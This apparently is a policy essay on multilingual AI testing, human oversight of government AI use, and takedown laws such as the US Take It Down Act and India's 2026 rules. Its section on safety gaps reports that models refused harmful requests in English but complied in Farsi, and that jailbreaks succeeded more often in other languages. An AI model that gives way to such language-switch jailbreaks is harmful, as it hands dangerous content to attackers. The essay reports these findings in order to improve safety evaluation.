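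Their tuberculosis example shows why translation is not enough. The disease is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so an English health test may contain few questions about it, and a Hindi translation will contain just as few. A model could score well in Hindi even though nobody had checked its answers to questions that many Indian patients ask. Correcting the awkward or inaccurate wording of machine-translated text would not fix this, because even a flawless translation would lack those questions.

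Bhatia and colleagues give Samiksha, an evaluation suite from Microsoft and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, as their example of a better method. Its developers worked with Accredited Social Health Activists, the community health workers who link Indian villages and neighbourhoods to the health system. These workers know how people look for health information and what stops them from getting it. The developers learned from them which terms people use and how long they like answers to be. Bhatia and colleagues do not report whether models rank differently on Samiksha than on a translated test. That comparison would show whether the extra effort changes which model a clinic should choose.

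Local tests for each use could become very expensive. Covering ten subjects in a hundred languages would take a thousand tests, even without accounting for regional differences. But requiring tests to match real uses also limits the cost. A clinic in Manila that wants a chatbot for reproductive health needs only a test of that subject in Tagalog. This suggests starting with languages and uses where someone is about to deploy a system, and making the deployer or supplier pay at least part of the cost.

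Some companies give selected researchers access to their models, but Bhatia and colleagues object that this lets companies choose their own evaluators. They want companies to protect good-faith researchers from legal threats, as many do for people who look for security flaws. They also want companies to publish their internal test results regularly and tell the communities that helped what has improved. Local researchers in CDT's four-language study felt that companies ignored them, so reporting back may matter most to the people whose help companies need.

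### Safety gaps between languages

Multilingual testing also matters for AI safety because models trained to refuse dangerous requests may not refuse them in every language. The 2023 commentary describes an early case in which testers working for OpenAI found that a model refused to write terrorist recruitment material in English but produced it when they asked in Farsi.

In 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a larger exercise with institutes and government offices from seven other countries and the European Union. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) summarises it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested safeguards against five kinds of harm. The safeguards were consistently weakest against jailbreaks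 (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), especially outside English.

Developers often measure a model's safety by having another AI model grade its answers. In the exercise, these grades differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of text online, so a company can't assume that automatic grading works in a language just because the language is well resourced.

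Later work suggests that safeguards are not always weakest in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of the configurations (36%) were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. One possible reason is that a model with a poor command of a language gives less usable answers to harmful requests. If so, some of this apparent safety could disappear as models get better at those languages.

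The study used a statistical model to separate four things that a simple jailbreak success rate combines: how robust the AI model is overall, how hard a given prompt is to resist, how much trouble the model has with a language, and whether a particular prompt is unusually dangerous in a particular language. Prompts that were unusually dangerous in a particular language clustered in lower-resource languages and in categories of physical harm such as theft and weapons. An average for each language would hide these prompts. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends reporting results by language and type of harm, and checking automated graders separately in each language.

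Its brief largely agrees with Bhatia and colleagues about translated tests, but for a different reason. A technical answer that adds little risk in one country may help an attacker considerably in another where controls on biological materials are weak. Judging that risk requires someone who knows the language, the science and the local rules, and few people do. The brief suggests sorting languages into tiers, with full testing for a priority group, basic testing for more languages, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. The priority group would reflect numbers of speakers, the variety of scripts and language families, available resources and where threats come from. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks should cover more languages than the priority group, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

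A company with almost no Quechua-speaking customers still has a reason to test its safeguards in Quechua, since a failure there could hurt people anywhere and damage the company. But that incentive covers only the gravest misuse, so it gives nobody a reason to check whether a model answers a Quechua speaker's questions about tuberculosis correctly.

Test questions about weapons also need different publication rules because they can be hazardous. The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep the questions private while publishing methods and overall results. That is compatible with most of what Bhatia and colleagues ask for, as long as someone independent can inspect the questions. National AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates.

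### Have the signatories kept their promise?

There is little evidence of follow-through so far. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, cited the New Delhi commitments in its July 2026 brief as recognition of the gap in testing. The brief offers guidance but contains no new test results from the companies. The Forum also acknowledges in the brief that most safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages.

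The most specific plan came from Anthropic, which announced it at the summit. According to The Asia Group, the company would develop locally relevant evaluations with Karya, which produces language data, Digital Green, which works with farmers, and Adalat AI, which makes software for courts. These are close to the domain-specific tests that Bhatia and colleagues want, but a plan announced on the same day as the promise is not yet evidence that the company has kept it. Seven months later, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments told the Associated Press that its products "lag in many African languages in particular", ABC News reported. That admission is useful, but buyers would learn more from published scores for each language.

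The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in which AI developers describe their safety practices and the OECD publishes their answers. Reports submitted by September 1, 2026 will feed into the next review. The companies also agreed to publish their usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but The Asia Group doesn't mention a deadline for the language tests. To show they have kept the promise, companies would need to name the languages they tested, explain who wrote the questions and publish all the scores, including low ones.

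## Limits on government use of AI and on laws that force automated moderation

Nicholas and Bhatia recommend that governments never rely solely on language models for high-stakes decisions. They also oppose laws that force online services to moderate content automatically.

### What "never solely" allows

The 2023 report's examples of high-stakes decisions are immigration status, the allocation of social services, and pretrial risk assessment, which predicts whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend. The advice applies in every language, including English. If a city assessed affordable housing applications with a model that had learned anti-Muslim bias from its training text, the city could turn down more Muslims, whatever language they wrote in. Nicholas and Bhatia consider the danger greater in languages other than English, where errors are more common and harder to trace. They also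 ask governments to consider people's rights before buying such systems and to publish any assessments they carry out.

The advice would still let an asylum officer use a model to summarise a long file or look for contradictions, as long as a person took part in the decision. In the executive summary, Nicholas and Bhatia word the condition differently and oppose high-stakes use "without oversight". That condition could be weaker, because an agency might claim to oversee a system when a manager only checked a sample of its decisions each month.

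Even the stricter wording is easy to satisfy on paper, because an official who approves 200 recommendations a day has formally decided every case. A model can also shape the outcome before any official sees the file, for instance by sending some applicants to a fast queue and others to a fraud investigator.

In another respect the wording may be too strict, since it also rules out automatic approvals. If software can confirm that a family plainly qualifies for food aid, waiting for an official's signature only delays the aid. A better rule for benefits might require a person for every refusal and let well-tested systems approve clear cases.

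Nicholas and Bhatia would allow a public-service chatbot that explains how to claim a benefit, because it does not decide the claim. The government would have to test it extensively in every language it offers and never use it to replace human staff entirely. Wrong information can still do serious harm, since someone who misses a deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date may lose the benefit just as if an official had refused the claim.

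### Google Translate and refugee vetting

In 2019, Yeganeh Torbati reported for ProPublica that US immigration officials had used Google Translate to vet refugees, including to read their social media posts. Google said its software could not replace human translators. Nicholas and Bhatia cite the story in describing the barriers people face when they seek asylum in a language other than English.

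The practice could pass a "never solely" test, because an officer still made the decision. But like the moderators who saw posts only in translation, an officer who read only the English version could not tell whether the software had turned a joke into a threat. The refugee might never learn which words counted against them. Translation software is much better now, but a useful safeguard would still be to have a qualified translator check any passage an officer intends to use against an applicant. That would cost far less than translating every post by hand.

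### Current rules on human oversight

The EU AI Act classifies many systems used in asylum, public benefits, policing and the courts as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand and override them, and agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not explicitly require those people to know the applicant's language.

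The EU AI Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, such as translating initial documents, an example from its preamble, unless they profile people. A translation tool like the one in the refugee case might therefore not be covered by the high-risk rules. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Under that timetable, an asylum applicant could not yet rely on them in December 2026.

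EU data protection law already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score could itself count as such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By that reasoning, an agency could not avoid the restriction by having an official approve whatever the software recommended.

An April 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, train the staff who operate them and provide human oversight. They must also offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memo gave agencies a year to adopt these safeguards, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. The memo does not bind the states, which run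 many of the benefit programmes and courts that Nicholas and Bhatia had in mind. It might also not cover a machine translation that an official treated only as background.

### How a deadline leads to wrongful removals

The advice against mandatory automated moderation also covers laws that have the same effect by setting short deadlines for removal.

A platform with a week to answer a complaint can send it to someone who knows the language. If it has only a few hours, it needs such a person on duty day and night for every language, which would be expensive for languages with few users. The platform therefore uses software, which can act immediately. If the law also punishes the platform for leaving an illegal post up but not for removing a legal one, it is safest removing anything doubtful. Posts whose meaning depends on context are especially likely to be removed. Nicholas and Bhatia give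 the example of a journalist who quotes a slur to document its use.

An invented example shows how the errors add up. Of one million posts on a platform, 10,000 break the rules, and the platform removes everything its filter flags. One filter catches 90% of the posts that break the rules and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones. A weaker filter, perhaps the best available for a neglected language, catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%.

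| | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 9,900 | 49,500 |
| Total removals | 18,900 | 55,500 |
| Share of removals that were correct | 48% | 11% |

More than half of the stronger filter's removals are mistakes, even though it wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable posts, because acceptable posts outnumber rule-breaking ones by 99 to one. It would have to lower that error rate to about 0.1% for 90% of its removals to be correct. The weaker filter leaves up four times as many rule-breaking posts as the stronger one and removes five times as many acceptable ones.

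The platform could avoid most of these mistakes by having people check each flagged post before removing it, but a short deadline makes this expensive. At 30 seconds a post, checking the weaker filter's 55,500 flags would take about 460 hours. If the posts all arrived together, the platform would need 13 reviewers working throughout to meet a 36-hour deadline, or 155 to meet a three-hour deadline.

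Current models may make fewer mistakes than either of these filters. The example also involves software that judges the meaning of new posts, but recent laws in the United States and India mainly encourage software that finds copies of known content.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also take down copies, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent* (2026). The FTC enforces the deadline, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs victims to a website where they can report platforms that miss it.

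The Act does not require automated tools. Before it passed, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Concerns Regarding the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a letter to senators that 11 other organisations also signed, argued that requiring platforms to find copies and meet the deadline "heavily incentivizes" automated filtering. It also objected that the bill's exceptions for consensual commercial pornography and matters of public concern applied to its criminal provisions but not to its removal process. The signatories also wanted encrypted services exempted, since their operators can't see what users send.

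The Act gives platforms little reason to resist a doubtful request. Proskauer's *Take It Down Act Signed into Law* explains that a platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to have been posted lawfully. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out that platforms have no such protection for refusing a request, and small platforms will often be unable to investigate in time. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), notes that platforms do not have to verify the claim or the claimant's identity. The Act also has no process for disputing a removal or restoring the image.

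These are reasonable predictions about how platforms will behave, but they do not show how many lawful images have been removed. Language matters less here than in Nicholas and Bhatia's other examples, because software can match copies of a photograph without reading any text. A reviewer would need to know the language mainly to assess a disputed request, for example by reading messages about whether the person consented.

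### India's three-hour rule

India's 2026 changes are closer to what Nicholas and Bhatia warned against. The country's electronics and IT ministry, MeitY, published the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* on February 10, and they took effect ten days later. The rules require platforms to comply with court orders and government removal notices within three hours instead of 36, and to act on complaints about intimate images, nudity or impersonation within two hours instead of 24.

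The rules also require large platforms to deploy measures, "including automated tools or other suitable mechanisms", to find depictions of rape or child sexual abuse and exact copies of content they have already removed on official orders. Previously, platforms only had to "endeavour to deploy" such tools. The new wording allows alternatives to automation, but it is hard to see how else a large platform could find every copy. Platforms that fail to comply risk losing their immunity for what users post, but they do not risk it by removing content under the rules.

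Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, about 130 times as many as in the previous six months, according to *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026). The company attributes the rise to automated detection of "100% identical copies" rather than to more official requests. The figure includes both justified restrictions and mistakes, so it doesn't measure the system's accuracy. The rules call for human oversight and regular reviews of the tools for accuracy and bias. Published results from those reviews would be more informative about how well the system works.

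On November 25, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the duty to find copies. Sinha (2026) reports in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that Meta had blocked birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that, according to the petition, had only the name or photograph of party leader Rahul Gandhi in common. Meta later restored some of the posts. It opposed the petition on December 3, and the court adjourned the case until January 18.

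The party has an interest in the outcome, but others have made similar complaints. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) is suing over two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings. The digital rights group SFLC.in found that Meta was withholding posts about a memoir by former Congress president Sonia Gandhi.

The petition argues that the system catches far more than exact copies. Yet even perfect matching could block harmless posts. Suppose the police order the removal of a post that pairs a politician's photograph with a false caption. If the software matches only the photograph, it will also block lawful posts that use the same picture, such as news reports or birthday greetings, and a single bad order can remove thousands of them.

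Since 2023, federal and state agencies, including the police, have been able to issue such orders for content that breaks any law. Sinha reports that they sent about 298,000 web addresses to platforms between March and July 2026. India's older blocking law, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2015, allowed blocking only on narrow grounds such as public order, and it required written reasons and a chance for affected users to respond. The newer rules do not require anyone to tell users about an order, although a High Court held in October that fairness requires telling them, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026).

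India's experience therefore provides little evidence about whether AI understands Hindi or Tamil, since software can find identical files without understanding either language. It better supports Nicholas and Bhatia's other objection, that governments can use automated moderation to suppress dissent.

### Why lawmakers want faster removal

Singh (2026) reports in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that Indian officials argue 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. An intimate image can reach a victim's family and employer within hours, and removing it later won't make them forget it. In its letter, CDT itself calls sharing such images "a profoundly harmful act". Tech Policy Press' *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns as TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes* reports that several organisations praised the American bill as a much-needed protection.

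CDT's research also strengthens the lawmakers' case. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites a CDT report on how platforms' opaque and inconsistent reporting processes can fail victims. If platforms handle requests badly when they set their own pace, a legal deadline is a natural response.

A short deadline seems justified for intimate images because the harm is severe and finding copies of an identified image is a narrow task. The 2023 advice is too broad here because it makes no exception for such cases. US lawmakers could limit wrongful removals by adding the exceptions CDT wanted, along with a quick way to dispute a request and restore a lawful image.

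The risk of violence is also a serious argument for laws that require moderation. Nicholas and Bhatia acknowledge that platforms faced criticism for failing to act on posts that incited violence and genocide in countries including Ethiopia, Nigeria and Myanmar. In such places, removing too little may be more dangerous than removing too much.

But a platform facing a deadline may still have no one who can read the posts. If the deadline starts with an official notice, enforcement also depends on officials wanting the incitement to stop, and in Myanmar the military itself spread propaganda against the Rohingya minority on Facebook. A law requiring enough qualified reviewers for each major language in a country would address the problem more directly. Nicholas and Bhatia welcome efforts to persuade companies to treat languages more equally, but persuasion had achieved little in the countries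 where violence followed.

### Who should set the standards

Nicholas and Bhatia also ask governments and international organisations to bring companies, affected users and others together to agree on standards for language models. They suggest the United Nations or the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, could coordinate the work. Otherwise companies set the norms themselves through what they build and disclose. OpenAI, for example, published some information about GPT-3's training data but almost none about GPT-4's.

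This is the vaguest of the recommendations. It leaves open who would represent the speakers of a language and what would happen if a company ignored the agreed standards. Without enforcement, the standards could be as loose as the New Delhi commitments.

Nicholas and Bhatia admit that there is no harmless way to decide when a system is good enough to use in a given language. If companies deploy systems too early, speakers of neglected languages suffer from the mistakes, but waiting for enough data leaves those speakers without useful tools and widens the divide between English and other languages. Nicholas and Bhatia call both outcomes "lose-lose" and argue that a body representing many interests is better placed than a company to decide which risks are worth taking.

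Such a body could make the choice less stark by allowing different uses at different levels of performance. In the invented example, it might let the stronger filter hide posts while a person checked them, but let the weaker one only flag posts for review. Harmful posts in the neglected language would stay up longer, but far fewer legitimate ones would disappear.
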